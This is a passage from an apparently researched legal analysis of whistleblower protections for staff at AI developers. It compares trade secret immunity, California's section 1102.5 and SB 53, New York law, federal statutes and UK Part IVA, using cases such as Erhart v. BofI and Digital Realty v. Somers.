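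The immunity does not cover a disclosure to the press, even if the company has committed a serious crime. A reporter is not an official and is usually not a lawyer, and a published disclosure is not made in confidence. But a person needs immunity only for trade secrets. If the person tells a newspaper only that nobody ran a particular test, the company may have a contract claim but no trade secret claim.

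### Court filings and the duty to give notice

A separate rule allows a person to include a trade secret in a complaint or other document filed in a lawsuit, as long as the filing is under seal, meaning that the court keeps it from the public. This rule is more generous in that it does not require a suspected violation or a particular purpose. Someone who sues an employer for retaliating against them for reporting a suspected violation may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, but must file every document containing it under seal and may not otherwise disclose it without a court order. A person who filed a public complaint and sent a copy to a newspaper would lose this protection.

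Employers must describe the immunity in any agreement about trade secrets or confidential information that they have made or updated with an employee, contractor or consultant since 11 May 2016. The agreement can instead refer to a separate policy on reporting violations. An employer that gives someone no notice cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) or its lawyers' fees when it sues that person under the federal trade secret statute. The penalty is mild, because the employer can still sue for ordinary damages and ask for an order against further disclosure. Someone who never received the notice may also not know that the immunity exists.

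### The EU's wider exception

Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim if the person acted "for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and did so to protect the general public interest. This exception is broader than the American immunity in three ways. It does not limit who may receive the disclosure, so it can cover a disclosure to a newspaper. It also extends to misconduct that is not illegal, and it covers acquiring a secret as well as disclosing it.

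The Directive does not define misconduct or wrongdoing. Skipping a test that the company had publicly promised would probably count. Releasing a dangerous model after honest and lawful deliberation might not, because the exception covers bad conduct, and a model can be dangerous without anyone having behaved badly. Under recital 20, the wrongdoing must also be "directly relevant", which should discourage people from publishing a whole training method to expose a single lie. The recital also allows a court to excuse someone who had every reason to believe in good faith that they met the conditions.

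The wording of Article 5(b) was a political compromise. Abazi (2016) recounts that the Commission's first proposal paid little attention to whistleblowers and that the European Parliament pushed for better exceptions. German business groups objected in BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016) that the result protected informants too strongly, while others still thought the protection weak. IP-Watch's *EU Council Green Lights Trade Secrets Directive* (2016) reports that when the Council, which represents national governments, approved the text, it left national authorities to decide whether a disclosure had been necessary. Article 5(b) does not mention necessity, so the Council's statement suggests a stricter reading than the wording does.

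Member states may protect trade secrets more strongly than the Directive requires, but they may not remove the Article 5 exceptions. However, the exceptions defeat only the civil remedies that the Directive provides, and as Dubey notes, national criminal laws on trade secrets still differ. The Directive also does not change contract law, so a company might try to sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement instead. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has its own defence for people who report through the channels it sets out.

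### The UK relied on existing law

The UK implemented the Trade Secrets Directive, while it was still an EU member, through the *Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018*. None of the 19 regulations is headed as an exception for whistleblowers. Regulation 3 makes a disclosure unlawful if it is a breach of confidence, so whether a disclosure is lawful depends on the ordinary English law of confidence and its public interest defence.

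The omission was deliberate. The Intellectual Property Office, the government agency responsible, said in a table attached to its *Consultation on draft regulations concerning trade secrets* that Article 5 needed no new legislation because case law, human rights law and existing statutes already covered it. Civil society groups disagreed and, according to the office's *Government response to technical consultation on Trade Secrets Regulations*, wanted an express public interest defence and penalties for abusive lawsuits. They also complained that companies would have six years to sue, while whistleblowers then had three months to bring a claim. The government maintained that measures already in UK law did not need repeating.

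It may have been right about the law, but the regulations refer to the defence only indirectly, so a researcher reading them would not find it. As originally made, regulation 3 let courts give companies wider protection only if that protection respected the safeguards listed in Article 1 of the Directive, which include Article 5. A lawyer could use this to argue that a British court should not grant a remedy that Article 5(b) would have ruled out.

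### The risk of taking documents

An insider with documents is easier to believe, but copying them can create liability that disclosure alone would not. The American immunity does not cover other unlawful acts, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". A researcher who logs in after leaving, or opens folders they never had permission to see, could face a computer crime claim even if every file goes to a prosecutor.

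*Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc* (2017), a case in the Southern District of California, shows how much copying a court may tolerate and what consequences the employee may face. Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI, a bank in San Diego, came to believe that the bank was breaking the law. According to the decision, he emailed confidential files to his personal account, printed customers' bank details and audit reports, and put draft minutes of the audit committee on a USB drive. He gave documents to the bank's main federal regulator. He also sent his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers for safekeeping, because he feared that the bank would destroy the evidence.

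Erhart sued for retaliation in 2015. The New York Times reported the suit the next day, and the share price of the bank's parent company fell 30%. The bank countersued within days. Its eight claims included breach of contract, fraud and unlawful computer access, but not misappropriation of trade secrets, so an immunity limited to trade secret law would not have protected Erhart against any of them.

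Erhart had to rely on public policy and whistleblower statutes. Judge Cynthia Bashant reasoned that an employer cannot sue an employee for giving documents to the government if those statutes allow it, Courthouse News reported. She required Erhart to show that copying the documents was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. She also accepted that fear that they would be destroyed could be a reason to copy them, according to Berger Montague (2017), a law firm that represents whistleblowers. In the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), she let the bank's contract and computer claims proceed toward trial.

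The jury found for Erhart on all six counterclaims that reached it and awarded him $1.5 million, according to Jury Verdict Alert's *Whistleblower sues bank employer*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in February 2025, almost ten years after he copied the files. The ruling is a weaker precedent than the result suggests, because *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025) is marked as not for publication and, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor* (2025), concerned the emotional and reputational harm he had suffered, not whether he was entitled to take the documents.

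The bank's chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, sued Erhart separately for copying personal information. Proskauer's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2024) reports that a state jury awarded Garrabrants $1,502 and the judge added more than $1.3 million in lawyers' fees. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 2023 because of an error in the jury instructions.

Mary Cafasso, who copied documents in bulk from General Dynamics, lost under much the same standard. Erhart also copied a lot, but he could connect many of his documents to particular suspicions, and he had a specific fear that evidence would disappear. A researcher who keeps one email confirming that nobody ran a safety test is in a far better position than one who downloads the safety team's whole folder. It is safer still to keep no documents, write down the date of the decision, who made it and which document records it, and tell the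 agency what to demand from the company. The notes may also contain confidential information, so they should go to a lawyer.

European law is slightly more lenient about copying. Unauthorised copying counts as unlawful acquisition under Article 4 of the Directive, but the Article 5 exceptions also cover acquisition. Someone who copied only what they needed to expose wrongdoing can therefore raise a defence to a trade secret claim, though not necessarily to a claim under criminal or data protection law.

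### Leaving out the technical details

Security is a reason not to publish technical documents, even when they would expose real misconduct. A test report may list the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, and a description of the company's network may help someone steal the model's weights.

But a governance failure usually concerns people and decisions. A former employee might write, "The company promised this test in its published policy, released the model in March, and had not run the test by then." That sentence contains no prompts, scores or code, doesn't explain how to attack the model, and gives a competitor nothing to copy. Trade secret law probably does little to restrict its disclosure, although a confidentiality agreement may still forbid it.

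Some failures are harder to describe without revealing engineering details. Bullock and Arnold want employees to be able to report security weaknesses that would let foreign countries steal model weights. If someone says publicly that a company has ignored such a weakness for six months, attackers learn that it exists, even if the speaker does not say where. Such a report should go to an authority in confidence, at least until the company has fixed the problem.

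Leaving out the details also makes an accusation harder to check, as with Toner's claim about safety processes. An American insider can partly solve this by giving the supporting evidence to an official under section 1833 and limiting any public statement to the decision itself. The official can then check the claim, but the public still has to wait for the official to comment publicly.

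## Which disclosures do existing US whistleblower laws protect?

Trade secret immunity does not stop a company from firing someone for making a confidential report. Other statutes protect against retaliation. Congress and the states have passed dozens, often after a scandal in a particular industry, but no federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI safety. Someone who wants to report a governance failure has to work out which law covers them, what it lets them report and to whom, and what they could recover if the company retaliated.

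### California's general law

A researcher who knows that a developer skipped a safety test may well work in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw) protects employees in any industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. They may report it to any government or law enforcement agency, to a manager with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem.

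California law can protect a disclosure even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for most safety researchers, or if the recipient already knows about the problem. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a nightclub fired a bartender who had complained to the owner about unpaid wages. The California Supreme Court held that the complaint counted as a disclosure even though the owner already knew about the wages. By the same reasoning, a researcher could make a disclosure by reporting a skipped test to the manager who cancelled it.

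An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and lawyers' fees, and may receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The employee only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

Section 1102.5 has two serious gaps for AI staff. It does not protect a warning about a danger that involves no violation of law, and it does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets or legal advice. A researcher who sends the attorney general a test plan containing attack prompts could be immune from a trade secret suit but have no claim under section 1102.5 if fired for it. A letter stating only that nobody ran the test would avoid that problem.

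Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI shows how the first gap can affect a case. Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024 and rose to a leadership post, alleges that xAI cofounder Jimmy Ba rejected his proposed safety measures and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to speak to company leaders about AI safety. He sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. That wording ties a safety concern to violations of law, as section 1102.5 requires, but a court may doubt that predicting a violation counts as disclosing one. Kim also alleges that Ba defied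 Elon Musk's instructions on safety testing, which may help explain the firing but does not make it unlawful.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, may find it easier to name a law that his employer allegedly broke. He sued in November 2025, alleging that the company fired him after he warned that its humanoid robots could fracture a person's skull. Long-standing safety rules cover dangerous machines in the workplace. Gruendel also alleges that Figure gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors, which could amount to fraud. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance.

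### How SB 53 makes a broken promise reportable

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect on 1 January 2026, too late to cover Kim's dismissal. It fills part of the first gap by turning some safety promises into legal duties. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" on catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

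Suppose the framework promises a biological weapons test before every release, and the company releases a model without one. Before 2026, the researcher would have had to argue that the broken promise deceived consumers. Now the company breaks the law simply by skipping the test, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company then publishes a report implying that it followed its framework, it may commit a second violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

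Any employee can report such a violation. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. But it expressly preserves other employees' right under section 1102.5 to report violations. For example, a sales engineer who overhears that the test never ran can report it to a government agency.

However, the promise has to be in the framework, which covers only catastrophic risks. A pledge in a blog post to study a chatbot's effect on teenagers probably creates no duty under SB 53. Vague wording also makes a breach harder to prove, because "we generally test" is a much weaker commitment than "we will test". A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the researcher should save a copy of the public version that was in place on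 the day of the release.

### The catastrophic-risk route

SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if they come from covered employees. A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities almost certainly qualifies, and an engineer who guards model weights probably does. It is much less clear whether a policy adviser or product manager does, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the category ambiguous. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition of a covered employee as unprecedented and narrow. An employee can be covered even if no critical safety incident has happened, because the definition depends on the employee's responsibilities.

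The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must result from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that gave harmful medical advice to thousands of people one at a time would not meet this test because the harm would not occur in a single incident.

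Commentary from before September 2025 can mislead because it may describe earlier drafts of SB 53, which set the threshold at more than 100 people and covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The legislature later lowered the threshold but protected fewer groups of people.

The route would probably not cover Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, because the damage is far below $1 billion and human users direct the attacks. Staff could argue more strongly that it covers the company's false report of its test results, because that report would itself violate SB 53 if it concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

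A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate. California's Office of Emergency Services is not on this list, although companies must report critical safety incidents to it. Someone warning of a danger that breaks no law is therefore better off writing to the attorney general, who also runs a whistleblower hotline, than to that office.

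SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making these disclosures, and unlike section 1102.5, its protection has no exception for trade secrets. Employees who sue can recover lawyers' fees, and the company faces the same heavy burden of proof as under section 1102.5. A judge can also order temporary relief, such as halting a dismissal, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Tech Policy Press criticizes the law for lacking a proper set of remedies and a limitation period. The criticism is partly fair because SB 53 does not list the damages an employee can win, but employees can still seek remedies under other state laws.

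Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that anyone accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about them. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised annual information about covered employees' reports, which should give the first indication of how often staff use the law. There appears to have been no public enforcement action over the law's whistleblower provisions yet.

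### New York protects more people and more warnings

New York has no whistleblower law specifically for AI, but its general law would protect many AI staff better than California's. Section 740 of the Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) covers former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff. They may report anything they reasonably believe to be illegal, as well as a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if that danger is legal and could not kill 50 people.

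The recipient must be a supervisor or a public body, such as a regulator, a prosecutor, a court or a member of Congress. Before going to a public body, the person must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious, and cases where the supervisor already knows and will not act. A researcher whose manager cancelled the test could probably rely on the second exception.

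Under New York's law, retaliation includes harming a former employee's present or future employment, so a company that gives a critic a malicious reference may be liable. Cancelling vested equity would probably count too, because the law forbids penalising former employees. Former employees have two years to sue and can win lost pay, lawyers' fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for wilful or malicious conduct, punitive damages. But if a court finds the claim baseless, it can order the employee to pay the company's legal fees. The law mainly helps people who work in New York. A researcher in San Francisco would have difficulty using it even if the company had an office in Manhattan.

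New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, contains no protection for whistleblowers in its final form. The bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had a section on employees' rights. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the section was in the law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and that amendments removed it in March 2026. Legislators probably removed it earlier, because MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they had already cut it from the bill, and Public.Law's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act*, which appears to be the December version, has no section on employees.

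Section 740 reduces the effect of the loss because it covers violations of any law. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), allows penalties against a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, someone working in New York will be able to report the skipped test under section 740 as a violation and, if it leaves the public in substantial and specific danger, also as a danger. But New York staff lack SB 53's anonymous internal channel and its ban on contracts that prevent reporting.

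### The federal routes

Federal whistleblower laws mostly protect money: investors' money or the government's. Four are the most useful to AI staff.

| Law | What a person may report | To whom | Main remedies and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or violations of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate | Reinstatement, back pay and legal costs; 180 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
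| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Violations of securities law | The SEC, before the retaliation happens | Reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs; usually six years to sue |
| False Claims Act | Fraud against the federal government | No fixed list; covers steps towards a lawsuit and other efforts to stop the fraud | Reinstatement, double back pay and other damages; three years to sue |
| Federal contractor laws | Contract-related violations, gross waste or mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement or a responsible manager | Reinstatement, back pay and other damages; three years to complain to an inspector general |

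Under Sarbanes-Oxley, skipping the test has to be part of a fraud. The clearest case is a company that told investors it tests every model before release. Deceiving customers may also be enough. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), employees of a drug-testing company complained that colleagues were falsifying clinical trial data. The Labor Department's review board held that a report of mail or wire fraud does not have to involve fraud against shareholders. A researcher who reports that colleagues invented safety test results for a customer could make a similar argument for protection, though federal courts need not follow the board.

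Sarbanes-Oxley also prevents a company from using an arbitration clause signed before the dispute to keep a retaliation claim under this law out of court.

Dodd-Frank has better remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. Digital Realty, a property company, fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that this definition excluded him from Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. A researcher who wants Dodd-Frank's protection should therefore report to the SEC in writing before, or at the same time as, telling a manager.

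The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Like Rule 21F-17, the award programme applies to private companies.

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the government recovers. The suit starts under seal so officials can investigate. To use the Act, the researcher would need to connect the skipped test to a request for government money. If the company billed an agency for a model after falsely certifying that it had run the test, the connection is straightforward. If neither the contract nor the company's statements to the agency mentioned testing, a false claim would be hard to show.

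The contractor laws are the closest federal equivalent to New York's section 740. One covers most civilian agencies, and another covers the Defense Department and NASA. Their wording does not require a reported danger to be illegal or to arise from the contract, so they may protect a researcher who has never worked on a government project. But they have exceptions for intelligence agencies, and courts could read the danger provision more narrowly.

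### What changes when a developer lists its shares or wins a federal contract

Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers companies whose shares are registered with the SEC or that must file regular reports with it, along with subsidiaries included in their accounts. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have met this condition for years, and Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta under Sarbanes-Oxley, alleging that it had punished him for reporting serious security failures. Meta denies this and says he performed poorly. His case concerns user data rather than AI, but an AI security researcher at Meta could use the same law.

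A company comes under Sarbanes-Oxley only when its registration takes effect, not when it announces a share offering or files confidentially, as OpenAI reportedly did in June 2026. Anthropic staff, too, are covered only against retaliation that happens after their company's registration takes effect. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned listing, but xAI had fired him nine months earlier, while it was private. Listing also changes what staff can report, because a listed company regularly makes statements to investors about its risks, and a safety failure that contradicts those statements can become a securities matter.

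The contractor laws apply when a company has a federal contract, whether or not it is publicly traded. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Contracts end, so a researcher would need to check whether the company still has one. Procurement rules also bar agencies from contracting with companies that make staff sign agreements that restrict them from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to government investigators. But a federal contract can weaken state protection, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the contract's terms.

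### Former staff, contractors and directors

Most of these laws protect workers against their employers, which causes difficulties for people who have left or never had an employment contract.

| Law | Former employees | Contractors | Outside directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Unclear if they report after leaving | Only those who legally count as employees | Probably not |
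| SB 53 | Not mentioned in the definition | Only those who legally count as employees | Probably not |
| New York section 740 | Yes, including harm to a later job | Yes, if they are individuals without employees | Probably not |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes, under Labor Department rules | Covers many employees of a listed company's contractors | Probably not |
| Dodd-Frank | Unclear for retaliation; can receive awards | Unclear for retaliation; can receive awards | Can sometimes receive awards |
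| False Claims Act | Courts disagree | Yes | Unclear |
| Federal contractor laws | Not mentioned | Covers subcontractors' employees and personal services contractors | Probably not |

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the False Claims Act protects people from retaliation after they leave a job, a harm that departing insiders fear. Debbi Potts resigned as a campus director at a Colorado college and then complained about the college to its accreditor. The college sued her for breaking her exit agreement. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not protect her, because the alleged retaliation came after she had left. In 2021 another appeals court disagreed in the case of David Felten, a doctor who alleged that his former hospital had blacklisted him. Whether a former AI researcher could sue under the Act over similar treatment may depend on where the case is heard.

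California forbids employers to punish someone for a report they made in an earlier job. This helps a researcher whose new employer learns of the report and fires them, but it does not clearly cover a report made to an agency after leaving. If a company cancels a researcher's equity because of a report, the researcher has a stronger claim if they made the report while still an employee. Anyone who intends to report a governance failure under California law therefore has a good reason to do so before their last day.

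California presumes that a worker labeled a contractor is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the person works free of its control and outside its usual business. A contractor who tests models every day under a manager's direction may well qualify as an employee.

Outside directors such as Toner have the least protection because they are not employees, unlike a chief scientist who also sits on the board. Any individual can report to the SEC, but its rules restrict awards for directors who learned of the misconduct from other people or through the company's compliance process. Such a director can sometimes qualify by waiting 120 days after the audit committee or a similar body learns of the misconduct. An award does not protect the director from a lawsuit for breach of fiduciary duty.

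### Why going to the press first is so risky

Almost all these statutes specify who may receive a report, and journalists are not among them. Two Boeing auditors, Matthew Tides and Nicholas Neumann, lost their jobs after speaking to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. They argued that Sarbanes-Oxley should protect them because a news story could bring the problem to the government's attention. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2011, reasoning that Congress had listed the permitted recipients and left out the media.

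Federal employees have more freedom than private ones. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on flights. The statute that protected him covers government staff, and employees of private AI developers have no equivalent. Connecticut law, unusually, protects some speech by private employees on matters of public concern. Federal labour law can also protect some staff who tell reporters about their own working conditions.

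Defenders of these limits usually argue that they let an official check a claim before anyone publishes it. That argument is weaker if the agency does nothing. None of the California or federal statutes discussed here gives an employee a general right to go to the press if the agency hasn't answered within a reasonable time.

Reporting to an agency before speaking to the press helps only partly. If a researcher writes to the attorney general in May and speaks to a newspaper in June, the company can say that it fired the researcher for the interview. Under California law, the company would have to prove that it would have fired the researcher even without the earlier report, which would not be difficult if the interview revealed confidential information. A retaliation lawsuit can also make some facts public. Reuters covered Kim's allegations from his court complaint, but he was already out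 of work by then.

### Could Congress displace the state laws?

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws for about as long as SB 53 has been in force. In December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order that raised the possibility of suing states over what it called "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to block one. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

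Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would override state AI laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a different draft, which would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law.

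A federal law aimed at state AI rules would probably leave section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 in place, because both apply to every industry. But the law could weaken section 1102.5 in practice. If Congress removed the duty to follow a published framework without replacing it, skipping a promised test would no longer violate SB 53, and a researcher in California would again have to show that the company had deceived someone. A researcher in New York could still report a substantial and specific danger to the public under section 740.

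## Which disclosures does UK law protect?

The main whistleblower law for a researcher at a London AI developer is Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which covers workers in every industry in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has a close equivalent. Part IVA protects warnings about danger as well as reports of lawbreaking and, under strict conditions, disclosures to a newspaper. But the official list of bodies that may receive reports has no entry for AI safety, so staff may have to rely on routes with stricter conditions.

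### Information, belief and the public interest

What a worker says meets the test in section 43B if it discloses information and the worker reasonably believes both that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed failures.

To be protected, a disclosure must convey information, which a bare accusation does not. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2010), the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals, illustrated the difference with a hospital. Telling managers that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks conveys information, but telling them that they are breaking safety rules only makes an allegation. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal warned tribunals against treating information and allegations as opposites. An allegation qualifies if it contains enough specific fact to tend to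 show the alleged failure. "The company is reckless" would not qualify. "The company released the model on 3 March without the biological weapons test its policy promised" contains enough fact, though the researcher would have other things to prove.

A disclosure can qualify for protection even if the belief behind it is wrong, as long as the belief is reasonable. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a lecturer reported a colleague for what he believed was the crime of inciting racial hatred. The Court of Appeal held that the report could qualify even though the law might not have covered the colleague's remarks, which concerned religion. Tribunals expect more of experts. A safety researcher who could have checked whether another team had run an apparently missing test, but didn't, may find it hard to show that the belief was reasonable.

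Parliament added the public interest requirement in 2013, mainly to exclude private quarrels over employment contracts. The leading case, *Chesterton v Nurmohamed* (2017), shows that it excludes little. Mohamed Nurmohamed, a manager at a London estate agency, alleged that the firm had manipulated its accounts to cut the commission of about 100 senior managers, including him. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding that he reasonably believed his disclosure was in the public interest. It considered how many people the wrongdoing affected, how badly, whether it was deliberate, and how prominent the wrongdoer was. The public interest need not be the worker's main motive. A disclosure that a developer skipped a safety test on a model with millions of users would easily meet the requirement, but a complaint about one researcher's bonus probably would not.

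### The listed failures

The *Employment Rights Act 1996* lists what a protected disclosure can be about: crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, and deliberate concealment of any of these. Since April 2026 the list has also included sexual harassment.

The legal obligation can arise under foreign law. A London researcher could therefore rely on California's SB 53 if the American parent company ignored its own published framework, even though the UK has no equivalent statute. A chief executive who lies to the board may breach a director's duties, which are legal obligations too. Breaking a promise made in a blog post is harder to bring within the protected categories, unless it misled consumers or put people in danger.

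A disclosure does not qualify for protection if making it is a crime. This excludes disclosures that breach the Official Secrets Acts, which still apply to anyone who has worked on classified tests with the government.

### Is a small chance of catastrophe a danger?

Health and safety is the most useful category for AI staff because it does not require anyone to have broken a law. It covers information tending to show that an individual's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". LawAI describes a hypothetical model that helps people make biological weapons but is legal to release. An employee in Britain could report that model without having to show that it might kill 50 people.

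The word "likely" limits this protection. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a consultant had warned that a client's redundancy plan could breach employment law. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not, so warning that a breach could happen was not enough. On that reading, a researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% appears to have no case.

I think that reading is too strict here, and that the statute's wording supports a broader one. It must be likely that somebody is in danger, but a person can be in danger even if they probably won't be harmed.

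Under criminal safety law, people can be endangered even if nobody is harmed. When prosecutors charged the Science Museum in London over bacteria in its cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held in 1993 that a possibility of danger to passers-by was enough. The House of Lords added in *R v Chargot* (2008) that the risk must be real and not merely hypothetical. These cases concern a different statute, and no tribunal appears to have applied them to an AI model, but they would help the researcher.

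Another problem is that the skipped test shows only that the company does not know whether the model is dangerous, since the model might have passed. The researcher's case is stronger with a second fact, such as that the previous model came close to the company's own danger threshold, but that fact is more likely to be a technical secret.

General forecasts are even less likely to be protected. Benton's argument that competition leads every company to underinvest in safety is an opinion about an industry, and a tribunal would probably find that it contains too little specific information.

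### Who may receive the disclosure

The conditions for a protected disclosure get harder as the audience gets wider.

| Recipient | Conditions beyond section 43B |
|---|---|
| Employer (section 43C) | None |
| Legal adviser (section 43D) | The worker is obtaining legal advice |
| Prescribed person (section 43F) | The worker reasonably believes that the matter is within the body's remit and that the information and any allegation are substantially true |
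| Anyone else (section 43G) | Reasonable belief in substantial truth; no motive of personal gain; one of three preconditions; disclosure reasonable in all the circumstances |
| Anyone else, for an exceptionally serious failure (section 43H) | As for section 43G, but the seriousness of the failure replaces the three preconditions |

The Act defines "employer" to include a former employer, so a researcher who has already left can still write to the company. That letter can also help a later, wider disclosure qualify for protection under section 43G, which requires at least one of three preconditions. The first is that the worker has already given substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person. The second is that the worker reasonably expects retaliation for telling either of them. The third is that no prescribed person exists for the failure and the worker reasonably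 believes that the employer would probably conceal or destroy the evidence.

A disclosure that meets a precondition must also be reasonable. A tribunal considers who received it, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer did about any earlier report. It also considers whether the worker followed the company's procedure and whether the disclosure broke a promise of secrecy the employer had made to someone else, such as a customer. There is no fixed waiting period. If the company ignores a worker's letter about a released model for two months, telling an outside evaluator such as METR could well be reasonable. Posting the letter on social media the day after sending it probably would not be.

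Unlike most American whistleblower laws, section 43G does not exclude any recipient in advance. Disclosing to an evaluator that understands the evidence and keeps it confidential should be easier to justify than disclosing to a newspaper.

The rule on personal gain would exclude someone who sells their story. A paid memoir like *Careless People* would probably not meet it, even if every allegation were true.

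Section 43H lets a worker disclose an exceptionally serious failure directly to an outsider. The official guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* points out that the legislation does not define "exceptionally serious" and leaves the question to tribunals and courts. The failure must actually be that serious, so the section does not protect a researcher who reasonably but wrongly believes it is. Knowingly releasing a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would surely qualify. A skipped test might not, if someone ran it a week later and the model passed. Section 43H has been decisive in few reported cases, so anyone who relies on it as a first resort takes a considerable risk.

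### No prescribed person for AI safety

Ministers choose the prescribed persons and define their remits in *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014*, which they amend from time to time. The version in force in April 2026 listed regulators for water, chiropractors and social housing, but none for AI. Neither that version nor the government's plain-language list, *Whistleblowing* (November 2025), included the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

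An amending order took effect on 2 June 2026. It added several bodies to the list and changed the remits of others, according to govukdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to government web pages. One addition was the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security firms (SIA, 2026). There is no sign that the AI Security Institute was added, but anyone about to make a report should check the current list.

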